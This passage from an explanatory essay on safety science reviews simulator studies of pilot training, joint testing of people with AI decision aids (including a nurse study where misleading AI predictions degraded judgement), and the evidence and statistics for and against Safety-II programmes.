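Landman and her colleagues tested one possible answer in 2018. They gave 20 airline pilots, with an average of about 17 years' professional flying, half an hour of practice in a simulator that behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft. Every pilot flew 14 short runs with the same three problems: an engine failure on take-off, and an engine failure and a stuck rudder while approaching the runway. The researchers split the pilots into two groups of ten and varied only how they arranged the practice.

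| | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| What pilots knew beforehand | What would fail and how to respond | On the first run of each pair, only that something would fail |
| Details of the failure | One or two versions, repeated | Side, timing and wind changed between runs |
| Order | All runs of one problem, then the next problem | Problems mixed |

The varied group took longer to identify failures during practice. An instructor who judged the session by how smoothly it went would probably have preferred the predictable version.

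In the main test, the pilots took off from an unfamiliar airport. The right engine slowly dropped to 40% power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised an engine problem and a rudder problem, but never both at once, and nobody had taught them how to land in that condition. With one engine pulling harder than the other, the aircraft tends to roll, and below about 80 knots the controls may not stop it. Three pilots in the predictable group became too slow and then added power, which makes the roll worse.

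| Result of the main test | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average power on the good engine when speed fell to 80 knots | 56% | 19% |
| Share of the last stage flown with a helpful difference in engine power | 18% | 46% |
| Pilots' own rating of how easy the events were to understand, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 3.95 |

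A difference of 70 percentage points in successful landings would be unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.002). But with ten pilots in each group, the real difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 87 points.

The study has other limitations. Assignment was not fully random, because the researchers moved three pilots to keep the groups balanced. Three pilots in the varied group briefly lost roll control during practice, which may have taught them more than the variety did, although the difference in landings was still significant when they were excluded. The test also came soon after the practice, whereas a real emergency might come months later.

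### The instrument that was slowly wrong

Before the main test, Landman's team ran another that is closer to what a supervisor of software faces. From take-off, the airspeed indicator in an otherwise sound aircraft read too low, by one more knot every second. A pilot could detect the fault by comparing the indicated speed with the aircraft's pitch, its response to the controls or its speed over the ground. Neither group's practice had dealt with instruments.

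The pilots who identified the fault took an average of 118 seconds after varied practice and 136 seconds after predictable practice. With nine usable times in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The researchers had not expected a difference, because they included this test to check that the groups were otherwise alike and to get everybody used to being surprised. Still, the result gives no clear sign that varied practice helps people notice a kind of failure they have not practised.

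Varied practice did not clearly help pilots notice the failure in the main test either. Pilots who correctly named the engine failure took 22 seconds after varied practice and 20.5 seconds after predictable practice. The two groups differed in what they did next. Varied practice seems to have given pilots a better understanding of how power, speed and control interact, which they could apply to a combination they had never met.

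The main test result is useful because Safety-II attributes some accidents to unusual combinations of familiar conditions, and the test posed a problem of that type. The airspeed fault resembles a decision aid that keeps displaying plausible but wrong output, and the experiment is much less encouraging about such failures.

Nobody seems to have published a matching experiment with air traffic controllers, though it would not be hard to design. Half the controllers could practise with a conflict aid that misses a conflict in the same way each time, and half with an aid that misses a conflict in one session, relies on a wrong wind forecast in the next and freezes in a third. Both groups would then face a new failure, such as the false markings in Borghini's simulation. Based on the pilots' results, I expect the varied group would manage the traffic better once they knew about the problem. I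 am less confident that they would discover it sooner, because false markings make a controller's screen look tidier than usual, whereas a pilot with a failing engine can feel the aircraft roll.

### Rules about resilience and surprise

European rules have brought both resilience and the handling of surprise and startle into crew resource management, the training that teaches airline crews to work together. EASA's guidance treats them as separate topics and divides resilience into mental flexibility and performance adaptation. For mental flexibility, crews learn to recognise critical changes, avoid relying too much on standard solutions and stay willing to revise their assumptions. For performance adaptation, they learn to adjust their actions to the conditions without freezing, overreacting or hesitating too long.

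People feel surprise when events do not fit their expectations. Startle is the body's quick reaction to something intense, such as a loud bang. A controller whose decision aid gives bad advice may be very surprised without being startled.

EASA also commissioned a study on handling these reactions. Field, Boland and colleagues (2018), in *Startle Effect Management*, describe a simple technique for a pilot who has just met something unexpected, and a training session to teach it. They developed both at NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, together with the airline KLM. Procedures of this type are short enough to remember under stress. One of them has four steps:

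1. Calm down by taking a deep breath, sitting up straight and relaxing the shoulders and hands.
2. Call out the basic flight readings.
3. Form a hypothesis about the problem.
4. Make a plan and carry it out.

A controller could easily adapt this procedure. To call out the basic facts, she might read the aircraft's altitudes from the radar instead of the aid's summary, and when forming a hypothesis, she would ask whether the aid is wrong. But the procedure begins only after she has been surprised, so she has no reason to start it if the aid's output looks normal.

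The rules' wording about flexibility is close to Safety-II, but it is hard to tell whether they have made flying safer. They apply to airline crews generally, so there is no obvious untrained group to compare them with, and accidents are too rare to reveal a modest improvement quickly. Teaching pilots that they ought to be flexible is also easier than making them flexible. Landman's varied group received no lecture on flexibility during the practice, and working out what had failed seems to have helped them.

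### Testing people and software together

How easily an operator can rescue failing software depends on the software as well as the operator's training. Researchers at Ohio State University's Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory want organisations to find out how easily the software they are buying can be rescued. The laboratory's director, Michael Rayo, developed a method called joint activity testing with Dane Morey and Woods, who is now an emeritus professor there. The method is therefore one of the few tests that come directly from resilience engineering.

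Engineers usually test the software by itself and report an average score. In joint activity testing, people use the software on increasingly difficult cases, including some where its advice is mediocre or misleading. They also work without it, for comparison. The researchers then plot performance against difficulty. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls these plots joint performance graphs and says they can reveal brittleness. The graphs can also show speed and accuracy separately, which matters because a team may stay accurate only by becoming very slow.

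Suppose an air traffic control company is choosing between two conflict aids. Controllers working without an aid catch 80 of 100 conflicts in a demanding simulator test. These are made-up results with each aid:

| Conflicts caught per 100 | When the aid is right | When the aid misleads | Average if it misleads 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid A | 98 | 30 | 94.6 |
| Aid B | 92 | 70 | 90.9 |

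The averages are:

0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 30 = 94.6

0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 70 = 90.9

Aid A has the better average, but when the aid misleads them, controllers using Aid A catch fewer than half as many conflicts as those using Aid B. A manager who saw only the averages would buy Aid A without knowing about this tradeoff. The better choice depends partly on how often each aid will mislead controllers in service, which nobody knows beforehand, and on whether a colleague or safety net would catch the conflicts that controllers miss.

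The Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory's *Concepts & Methods* describes joint activity testing as a way to extrapolate from tested cases to scenarios that nobody explicitly tested. For unanticipated failures, this is the laboratory's most interesting claim and the hardest to establish. If controllers catch 90% of conflicts when the aid's predictions are off by 1 mile, 75% at 2 miles and 40% at 3 miles, a manager can reasonably expect trouble at 4. But she can infer very little from those results about whether controllers would notice a solver reporting work it has not done, because that failure differs in kind from a prediction error.

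According to the university's page about brittleness, the method enables predictions beyond the test conditions. The page also advertises the method for licensing, so this claim should be tested. A researcher could publish a forecast from one set of cases, then have someone else invent new failures and see how close the forecast came.

*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), an outside review of approaches to designing software that people work with, describes the laboratory's work as promising but "not yet definitive". A National Academies committee examined the broader field in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). It found several promising ways to evaluate whether teams of people and AI can cope at the limits of the AI's competence, but thought that researchers still needed to develop and validate them.

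### Nurses and a red bar

In the laboratory's largest experiment so far, Morey, Rayo and Woods asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. They published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025.

Participants always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other basic information. In some cases they had no AI help. In others they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, shown as a percentage with a solid red bar, or AI annotations on the data that seemed relevant, or both. They rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who had become emergencies and low ratings to those who had not.

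*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI predictions than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

Performance can be "more than 100% worse" because the percentages are changes in concern relative to the gap that participants put between emergency and non-emergency patients when working alone. Suppose participants without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 60% then raises their concern for an emergency patient by 1.8 points, to 8.8. If the AI misleads them and they do 110% worse, their concern falls by 3.3 points, to 3.7, which is slightly lower than their usual concern for a non-emergency patient.

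Some of the most misleading predictions concerned patients whom participants judged easily without help. The AI had trouble with cases that were routine for nurses. Since neither was better on every case, they should have done well together if each had caught the other's mistakes independently, as in Radpour's argument for combining imperfect checkers. But the participants lost much of their own skill in the cases where the AI's predictions most needed correcting.

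Adding annotations to explain the prediction did not significantly protect them, even though the annotations sometimes pointed to data that did not support it. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the indicator "swept everything else away". Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect, helping when they were good and misleading when they were bad.

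Follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that the AI affected how they assessed the patient in the first place. The researchers therefore do not think the participants were lazy. If the analyses are correct, telling people to be more careful will not help much. Having them write down their own rating before they see the prediction might help, but this experiment did not test that.

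The sample of 462 people was large for this kind of research, since most of the laboratory's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants. But only 12 were licensed nurses, and most of the students were undergraduates. The researchers took clinical experience into account and say that, across studies, neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Still, 12 licensed nurses are too few to settle the old argument about whether experts behave differently. Giving a rating on a screen also differs from treating a patient, because a nurse on a ward can go and look at the patient.

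The study's recommendation may be its most useful part for a control room. According to Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025), the study proposes two minimum requirements for using AI in such work. People and the AI should be tested together, and the tests should cover the full range of AI performance, from strong to weak. Neither the European rules on AI in aviation nor the FAA's validation of SMART explicitly included these requirements. If either had, the public could ask how often traffic managers spotted a bad recommendation in tests.

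Morey and his co-authors also warn against using the test only to find bugs to fix. They don't object to patching the software when a test exposes a misleading prediction, but every test misses some weaknesses and a patch can introduce new ones. They would therefore put more effort into helping people recognise and recover from the mistakes that remain. Their preliminary design principles start with the idea that a machine should reveal how its model of the world differs from the world itself, even when it has not detected the difference. A conflict aid could do this by displaying the wind it assumes.

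### One surprise per person

An experiment can completely surprise a participant only once. After the first failure, she knows that failures are possible and will watch for another. Landman's team used this deliberately, giving both groups the airspeed fault before the main test so that they would be about equally alert during it. This made the comparison between groups fairer, but both groups were probably more suspicious than a crew on a routine flight.

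A researcher who wants an honest measure of detection can therefore take one result from each person: she noticed the failure, or she did not. Results of this kind require many people. Suppose that 40% of controllers with ordinary training notice a certain failure in time, and a new course is supposed to raise this to 60%. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of finding a real improvement of that size (the power of the study), and accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is:

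n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two 0.5s come from the average of 40% and 60%. This works out as:

n = (1.386 + 0.582)² ÷ 0.04 ≈ 97

So the study needs 97 controllers in each group, or 194 altogether. The number depends heavily on how much the course helps:

| Share who notice, before and after the improvement | People in each group |
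|---|---|
| 20% and 90% | 7 |
| 40% and 80% | 23 |
| 40% and 60% | 97 |
| 40% and 50% | 388 |

The first row has the same percentages as the landings in Landman's main test, where the difference was large enough to detect with 20 pilots. If varied practice had raised success from 40% to 60%, an experiment with ten people in each group would have had only about a 14% chance of detecting the improvement. A small study that finds no benefit from training is therefore weak evidence that the training failed. Small studies that do find a benefit tend to exaggerate it, because they can detect only large differences.

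Measuring how long people take to notice a failure can help, because a time carries more information than a yes or no. But somebody who never notices has no time to record. In Landman's main test, only 12 of the 20 pilots correctly named the rudder failure aloud. Those with varied practice took 11 seconds on average and the others took 24, but these averages come from only five and seven pilots, and the difference was not statistically significant.

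Few companies could release 194 controllers at once for an experiment. A company that trains 50 a year could instead add one surprise failure to each controller's regular simulator session and have enough results in about four years. It should use several different failures, because early participants could tell the others what to expect. Using ten faults that the trainers have never discussed would also give the company some evidence of readiness for new faults, whereas using one would show only whether training helps with that fault. The company would have too few results to compare the ten faults with each other.

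Students would be easier to recruit, as they were for the nurse study. They are suitable for checking whether a display misleads people in general, but they are poor substitutes for controllers who have spent ten years learning what normal traffic looks like. That knowledge may be what lets someone notice a fault nobody has described.

### Varied practice or Safety-II?

Landman's result is encouraging for trainers, but little of the credit belongs to Safety-II. Her team varied the practice largely because of research on learning. When irrelevant details change from one exercise to the next, people are more likely to learn the principle the exercises share. Mixing the problems makes learners choose a method as well as carry it out, which is why some mathematics teachers mix different types of question on one page. A manager who had never heard of Hollnagel could adopt varied practice because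 predictable training is a known weakness, and fixing known weaknesses is ordinary Safety-I.

Some of the team's language overlaps with that of resilience engineering. They wanted pilots to develop adaptable skills and to make sense of unfamiliar events. Proponents of Safety-II can fairly say that the result supports their view of people as a resource, provided they get suitable practice. But the experiment did not include any study of successful everyday work, so it does not show that such study is the way to provide that practice.

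Joint activity testing has a better claim to being a resilience engineering method, because it applies Woods's ideas about brittleness and its inventors put recovering from failures ahead of patching them. The nurse study shows that the method can find a serious weakness that separate tests of the nurses and the AI would miss. But the study didn't try out a fix. An engineer who prefers Safety-I could read the same results as a reason to remove the red bar, or to keep the AI away from the cases it handles badly.

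To isolate the contribution of Safety-II, an experiment would need at least three groups of controllers:

| Group | Training before the surprise |
|---|---|
| 1 | Predictable failures |
| 2 | Varied failures, plus extra hours of ordinary simulator work |
| 3 | Varied failures, plus the same number of hours spent on Safety-II |

In those hours, the third group might study how experienced colleagues keep an ordinary shift running, practise asking for less traffic when evidence of a problem is weak, and discuss small corrections they have made to the aid. Comparing groups 1 and 2 would mainly test varied practice, so only comparing groups 2 and 3 would test what Safety-II adds. Those two groups must train for the same number of hours so that longer training can't explain a better result in the third group. With 97 people in each group, the experiment would need 291 controllers.

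Even this would leave out much of what affects an operator's decisions at work. An instructor can tell a controller in a simulator that she may hold back traffic whenever she is uneasy, but at work she also has to consider whether anyone is free to help and how her manager reacted the last time she delayed thirty flights unnecessarily.

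## Does Safety-II improve safety in working operations?

Simulators leave out most of those pressures, so the most important evidence comes from real flights, control rooms and hospital wards. Plenty of that evidence shows how often people deal with disturbances, but very little shows whether a Safety-II programme makes them better at it.

### One flight in five

The best-known figure comes from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written by a group of American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots. The report uses observations from 9,155 flights worldwide, collected by the cockpit programme that led to ICAO's survey of controllers. Observers recorded a malfunction as a threat on 20% of normal flights and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had planned it and entered it in the computer.

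The 20% also includes defects that affected the operation but that the airline already knew about and could legally fly with, so it is not a count of surprises. A crew who learn before departure that a system is out of service have extra work, but they usually have a procedure for it too.

The group also describes a few failures that had no checklist. In 2005 a software fault on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth let the autopilot and the primary flight computer use data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The aircraft's documents had no specific instructions for this unanticipated failure of automation, but the crew kept control by using their knowledge and experience. Some interviewees thought such failures might be becoming more common because manufacturers now connect aircraft systems so closely that they struggle to test every combination.

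Cases like this cannot show how often crews cope with malfunctions. The group found malfunctions in over half of the 20 major incidents it reviewed, but in only 15% of the 26 accidents. The incidents were bound to include many successes, because malfunctions that crews handle badly may become accidents instead, so the difference does not show that crews nearly always cope. The group also reviewed only events that involved control of the flight path, and warns that its percentages do not represent all accidents and incidents.

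David Woods and Nadine Sarter were members of the group, so its attention to what pilots do well is not entirely independent of resilience engineering. The 20% figure is more independent, because the organisation that runs the cockpit observations supplied the data.

### NASA asks about successes

Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, looked for data on what pilots and controllers do right. Human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents, and they worried that NASA and private companies were planning to automate more of aviation for that reason without knowing how many accidents people prevent.

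In one study, researchers interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe an unexpected event from routine work. The pilots described comparing the time they had with the time they needed, listening to other crews on the radio for early signs of trouble, and slowing down to make room for other aircraft. One crew that had hit a bird told everyone on the frequency, which took effort and mainly helped the aircraft behind them.

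The researchers also questioned 12 tower controllers, who had an average of 33 years' experience. Nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no procedure specified, and seven of those said they did so at least once a day. Eleven said they added a safety margin at least once in every session at their position. Before answering, the controllers had heard a presentation on the principles of resilience engineering. All 12 then said that they performed resiliently at work. Experienced people would probably say this after hearing resilience described as a good thing.

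Flight records are harder to influence. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at 32 American airports, in which only 12.4% of flights stayed within 300 feet and one mile of the published route all the way down. This confirms on a large scale that work-as-done differs from work-as-imagined, but it does not show how many of the other flights left the route to avoid a storm, at a controller's request, or through careless flying.

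Holbrook, Prinzel and colleagues have since applied the same method to approach control. In *How Do Pilots and Controllers Manage Routine Contingencies During RNAV Arrivals?*, they combined interviews with incident reports to study how people handle disturbances on arrivals at Charlotte. Like the earlier project, the study identified useful behaviour but did not test a way of producing more of it.

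### 157,000 interventions

Holbrook's 2024 slides, *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management*, estimate that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each time that pilot error contributes to an accident.

This is a striking ratio, but an intervention is not the same as a prevented accident. Often a second pilot, an alarm or plain luck would have kept the flight safe. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 interventions really prevents an accident:

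157,000 ÷ 10,000 = 15.7

If 1 in 10,000 pilot interventions prevents an accident, pilots would prevent about 16 accidents for each one to which their errors contribute. If only 1 in 1,000,000 does, they would prevent 0.16, and the case for replacing them would look much better. The break-even point is 1 in 157,000. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention, so an argument about automation should not rest on the raw ratio of interventions to accidents.

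### When success is a bad guide

In *Analysis of the roles of pilots and controllers in the resilience of air traffic management*, Stroeve, van Doorn and Everdij (2015) examined 459 disturbances and the strategies that pilots and controllers use against them. They judged that the strategies improved safety for most of the disturbances and made a negligible difference for the rest. The effects on capacity, cost and the environment were mostly negligible, but they were negative for a variety of disturbances. This fits Provan and colleagues' idea of a sacrifice judgement.

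None of the effects on safety was negative, which is a little suspicious because real adaptations sometimes go wrong, as Hollnagel insists. The study is a qualitative analysis of strategies, and a sensible strategy can still fail when a tired person uses it at the wrong moment. Stroeve and colleagues therefore give good evidence that pilots and controllers have useful ways of handling a wide range of problems, but weaker evidence about how well these work on a particular day.

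Landings illustrate the difficulty. An approach is unstable when, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high as it nears the runway. Airlines generally tell crews to abandon such an approach and go around, but crews rarely did so in the observations used by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group. The last column shows the group's percentages applied to 1,000 unstable approaches.

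| What happened after an unstable approach | Share | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe landing, everything within limits | 87% | 870 |
| Safe landing, but outside some limit, such as landing slightly long | 10% | 100 |
| Go-around | 3% | 30 |

In 98% of the go-arounds, the aircraft exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Judged by these outcomes, continuing to land looks better than following the rule to go around.

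A supporter of Safety-II could say that crews are using their judgement and are nearly always right. An airline safety manager could reply that the rule exists to prevent rare runway overruns, and that crews learn to ignore it after hundreds of good landings. The figures are compatible with both views. They also suggest that crews need more practice at going around, whichever view is right.

Holbrook and colleagues warn against confusing good behaviour with good results. They note that abandoning a take-off, for example, can be safer or more dangerous depending on the circumstances. A programme that identified "what went right" only by outcomes would count many lucky escapes as successes.

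### Why good adaptation does not prove the programme

Suppose that controllers at a centre deal successfully with 97 of every 100 disturbances. Their managers introduce Safety-II, hold workshops and praise people for adapting, but a year later the success rate is the same. The programme has had no effect on adaptation, even though adaptation is as important as before. Evidence that adaptation matters is therefore not enough to show that a Safety-II programme will improve it.

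A Safety-II programme could make staff less able to adapt. If managers turn a clever local habit into a procedure for everyone, people have to follow it where it doesn't suit the traffic. If observations and discussions take staff away from the control room, fewer people are there to help when something goes wrong.

The same observations also support other policies. An engineer who reads that crews deal with malfunctions on one flight in five might decide to build more reliable aircraft. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group treats the figure as a reason to consider reliability when planning future operations, and it recommends attention to training and equipment as well as to what pilots do well. To justify Safety-II in particular, researchers have to introduce it in some operations but not others and compare the results.

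### What airlines and air traffic companies have tried

Several organisations now run schemes for learning from normal operations, including American Airlines, Southwest, Cathay Pacific, Japan Airlines and ENAIRE, which provides air traffic control in Spain. Their adoption is encouraging because these organisations have a lot to lose from accidents. It does not show that the schemes improve safety, since companies often adopt management ideas before anyone knows whether they work.

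NATS has one of the more specific schemes, the Day-to-Day Safety Survey, which the Irish Aviation Authority also uses. As Holbrook and colleagues describe it, observers watch controllers and record positive behaviour in five areas: scanning the screen, listening, leaving themselves a margin, writing down and reading back instructions as they speak and hear them, and managing flight strips. Unlike ICAO's survey, it is designed to record what controllers do before any threat appears.

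But the new survey just collects information, and Holbrook and colleagues claim only that it may provide insights over time. To evaluate the effect on safety, NATS could, for example, check whether controllers who score well on leaving a margin have fewer losses of separation in similar traffic, and whether coaching the others changes their results. Without the first check, managers could spend years improving a score that has nothing to do with safety.

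Reporting schemes have a different weakness. The controllers in the NASA study agreed that there should be a system for reporting successes, but thought their colleagues would rarely use it because coping with disturbances was their job. People would therefore report the spectacular successes, such as talking a novice pilot down through cloud, and a manager who wanted to learn about ordinary work would get another collection of rare events.

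### Hospital projects

Hospitals are in some ways a better place to test Safety-II, because harm to patients is common enough for researchers to count. If 5 in 100 patients on a ward are harmed, a study of 1,000 patients would include about 50 cases.

One type of project changes the daily safety huddle, a short meeting in which staff discuss risks. *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles* (2022) uses several methods to examine people's experience of learning from huddles that also cover everyday work, including what staff do well and how they adapt to difficult conditions. It makes sense to examine experience first because a meeting that staff find pointless will not last. But people can enjoy a meeting and learn from it without any reduction in harm to patients.

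*Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of a subject in which interest has grown quickly. A systematic review uses a stated method to search for all the relevant studies, so it is less likely than an enthusiast's account to include only the projects that went well. But a review of tools for learning may include few studies that measured harm, even if it covers many studies overall, so reviewers have to count those separately.

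The comparison group matters as much as the outcome. Suppose that a hospital introduces the new huddles on some of its wards, and that these are the results:

| Patients harmed per 1,000 | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wards with the new huddles | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Wards without them | 50 | 42 | −8 |

Looking only at the first row, a researcher would conclude that the huddles prevented 10 cases of harm per 1,000 patients. The second row suggests that the rate would have fallen by 8 without them, perhaps because the hospital hired more nurses. The huddles therefore prevented at most 2 cases per 1,000, and that difference may be due to chance. The overestimate is larger when managers choose the wards that had the worst previous year, because unusually bad years tend to be followed by more normal ones.

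### Is Cooper right that there is no evidence?

The best-known criticism of the evidence is Cooper's *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020), which he calls a position paper intended to start an academic debate. He groups Safety-II with two related movements under the name New View. Cooper writes that no published, peer-reviewed empirical evidence shows whether any part of the New View is valid, and that nobody knows whether it reduces incidents or injuries.

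The broad version of his claim, that there is no evidence for any part of New View, was already too strong when he made it. Five years earlier, Stroeve and colleagues had published evidence in a peer-reviewed journal for one of New View's central propositions, that people create safety by adapting. The observations of airline crews also support this proposition, though neither is conclusive.

The narrow version, about incidents and injuries, was much harder to dispute. In the same year, *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) reached a similar judgement from a friendlier position, since David Provan was also the lead author of *Safety II professionals*, the proposal for guided adaptability. The manifesto says that systematic reviews keep finding many publications on each safety theory but very few evaluations of practices based on it, and that those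 few use poor methods. It applies this criticism to resilience engineering and Safety-II by name. It argues that industry adopts the early ideas before anyone has tested them, and that researchers then write more and more about the ideas without finding out whether they work.

The huddle study and the review by Birkeli and colleagues appeared after Cooper's article, so it would now be wrong to say that researchers are ignoring Safety-II in practice. But a study of people's experience does not refute Cooper's narrow claim. That would require evidence that workplaces using Safety-II had fewer incidents or injuries than similar workplaces without it. Cooper's article does not cover findings since 2020, so anyone citing it as a description of the current evidence would need to check later research.

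He says that nobody knows whether Safety-II works, so his claim is also not evidence that it fails. A manager with no evidence either way has to compare the programme's cost with other uses of the money, and the alternatives are not much better supported. Rae and colleagues say that safety science has no empirical basis for preferring any way of managing safety to any other. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* (Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh, 2018) acknowledges that, despite major investment in helping hospitals learn from errors, which is the Safety-I approach, relatively few evaluations show convincing reductions in harm or death.

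American airlines seem to be the great success of Safety-I, although the evidence is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in 1998, aimed to cut the rate of deaths by 80% by 2007, mainly through specific safety improvements, and reported a fall of 83%. This is far better than any result yet reported for Safety-II. But aircraft technology also improved over those years and pilots adapted to it, so the programme may not account for the whole fall. Simple before-and-after comparisons need the same caution whether they are used to support Safety-I or Safety-II.

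### Why accident counts rarely settle it

Suppose that a company watches 3,000 operations after introducing Safety-II and sees no failures. It is tempting to conclude that the operation is now extremely safe. To see how much the company has learned, let p be the true probability of failure in each operation, and assume that the operations are independent. The probability of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that makes the probability 5%:

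(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

So the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of operations gives nearly the same answer.

| Operations without a failure | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.5 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

The first row applies to the unstable approaches. If crews continue 300 of them and land safely every time, the chance of a crash could still be as high as 1 in 100, which no airline would accept. The third row gives the number of accident-free flights an airline would need to show that it was at least as safe as the 2012 world average.

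The calculation may be too optimistic for an automated decision system. If every sector uses the same software, 3,000 operations on one calm day are far from 3,000 independent tests, because none of them includes the strong winds that would expose the fault. A software update can also make earlier operations a poor guide to later ones.

It takes even more flights to show that a programme has improved safety. Suppose that Safety-II halves the accident rate, from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. The number of flights needed in each group is roughly:

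n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.000002 + 0.000001) ÷ (0.000002 − 0.000001)² ≈ 23.5 million

Comparing two groups to detect a halving of accidents would require 47 million flights, more than all the world's airlines flew in 2012. Few programmes are likely to have so large an effect, and detecting a smaller one would require more flights.

Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, at a rate of one fatal accident in 10 million operations, the effect of a safety measure could take up to six years to show in accident statistics. An airline or air traffic control company changes many other things in that time, so even after waiting that long, nobody can tell which change made the difference.

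Reports of minor incidents are more plentiful, but a programme may change how many people report. For example, staff might report 100 of the 400 incidents in one year, then 180 of 300 the next year because Safety-II has made them less afraid of blame. Reports would have risen by 80% although incidents had fallen by a quarter, so a manager who judged the programme by its reports would think incidents had increased and cancel it.

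### Measuring detection and recovery

Besides accidents and opinions, studies can measure outcomes that occur often enough to count and are plausibly connected with safety. The most relevant for supervising an automated decision system are how often the supervisor detects its errors, how long detection takes, and whether she recovers from them before the safety margin is gone.

To measure these, researchers need a record of errors that does not depend on the supervisor. For the conflict aid with the wrong wind forecast, an engineer could compare the forecast with winds measured by aircraft, work out when the aid's predictions became badly wrong, and look for the controller's first correction. The comparison would also reveal errors that nobody noticed at the time.

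The misses have to stay in the results. Here are made-up figures for a control centre in the year before and the year after it adopts Safety-II:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors by the aid | 80 | 150 |
| Errors that controllers corrected in time | 60 | 90 |
| Share corrected in time | 75% | 60% |
| Average time to correct those errors | 60 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Errors not corrected in time | 20 | 60 |

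A count of successful recoveries is almost useless without a count of the occasions when recovery was needed. A newsletter could truthfully report that successful recoveries had risen by half and that controllers were 15 seconds faster, even though they let through three times as many errors as before. The programme may have failed, or a software update may have introduced errors that were harder to see.

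Holbrook and colleagues tried a method that could help with such counting. They trained a machine-learning program on flight records, half of them from flights that were too fast when they reached 1,000 feet on approach. The program estimated, moment by moment, how likely a flight was to end up too fast. On some flights that ended normally, the estimate rose and then dropped. On one of these flights, the selected speed came down, the nose rose slightly and the aircraft slowed.

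An airline could use this program to find thousands of possible recoveries without asking anyone to report them. It could then calculate the share of risky approaches that crews brought back under control, and see whether that share rose after a change in training. But the program can only find outcomes that someone has defined beforehand, such as flying too fast at 1,000 feet. The records also don't show why the pilot acted, so an interviewer would have to ask, preferably soon after the flight.

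Researchers can't define the outcome as precisely for unanticipated failures, but they could use broader measures that apply to almost any failure. These include the time from the first abnormal output to the first request for help, the smallest distance between aircraft during the recovery, and how far traffic exceeded what the controller could handle by hand. At NATS in 2023, four hours passed before anyone called the manufacturer. That delay would have been a useful measurement even though nobody had predicted the flight plan that caused the failure.

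A fair test would also need control centres that had not yet started the programme. A company with 12 centres could choose six at random to begin this year and let the others begin next year, which would probably cause less resentment than excluding half of them permanently. The number of centres matters more than the number of controllers, because controllers at one centre share the same managers, traffic and software. Twelve centres is a small sample, so several companies might have to pool theirs. They should also record delays, since a centre can make almost any recovery easier by accepting fewer aircraft, which costs the airlines money.

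## What do critics say is wrong with Safety-II, and what would they do instead?

Because so few studies have measured outcomes, critics have mostly attacked the reasoning behind Safety-II. The most thorough critic is Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT who helped edit the founding book of resilience engineering. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls Safety-II "a giant step backward". She draws only on Hollnagel's two books on the subject, so her criticism does not always apply to other people's versions of his ideas. *Safety-III*, her shorter and later version, makes the same argument with examples mostly from health care.

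People on both sides of this argument have something to gain. Leveson recommends methods that she invented. Cooper, who wrote *The Emperor has no clothes*, works for his own consultancy, BSMS Inc. He praises behaviour-based safety, in which workers observe how safely their colleagues work, as one of the most successful approaches in the history of safety science, but he cites his own article for this and declares no competing interests. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) lists, without endorsing it, the complaint that research and business are so intertwined that researchers profit from advertising their differences. That complaint also applies to people who sell Safety-II. These interests are a reason to check how each side describes the other, though they don't make anyone's argument wrong.

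### Has anyone practised Safety-I?

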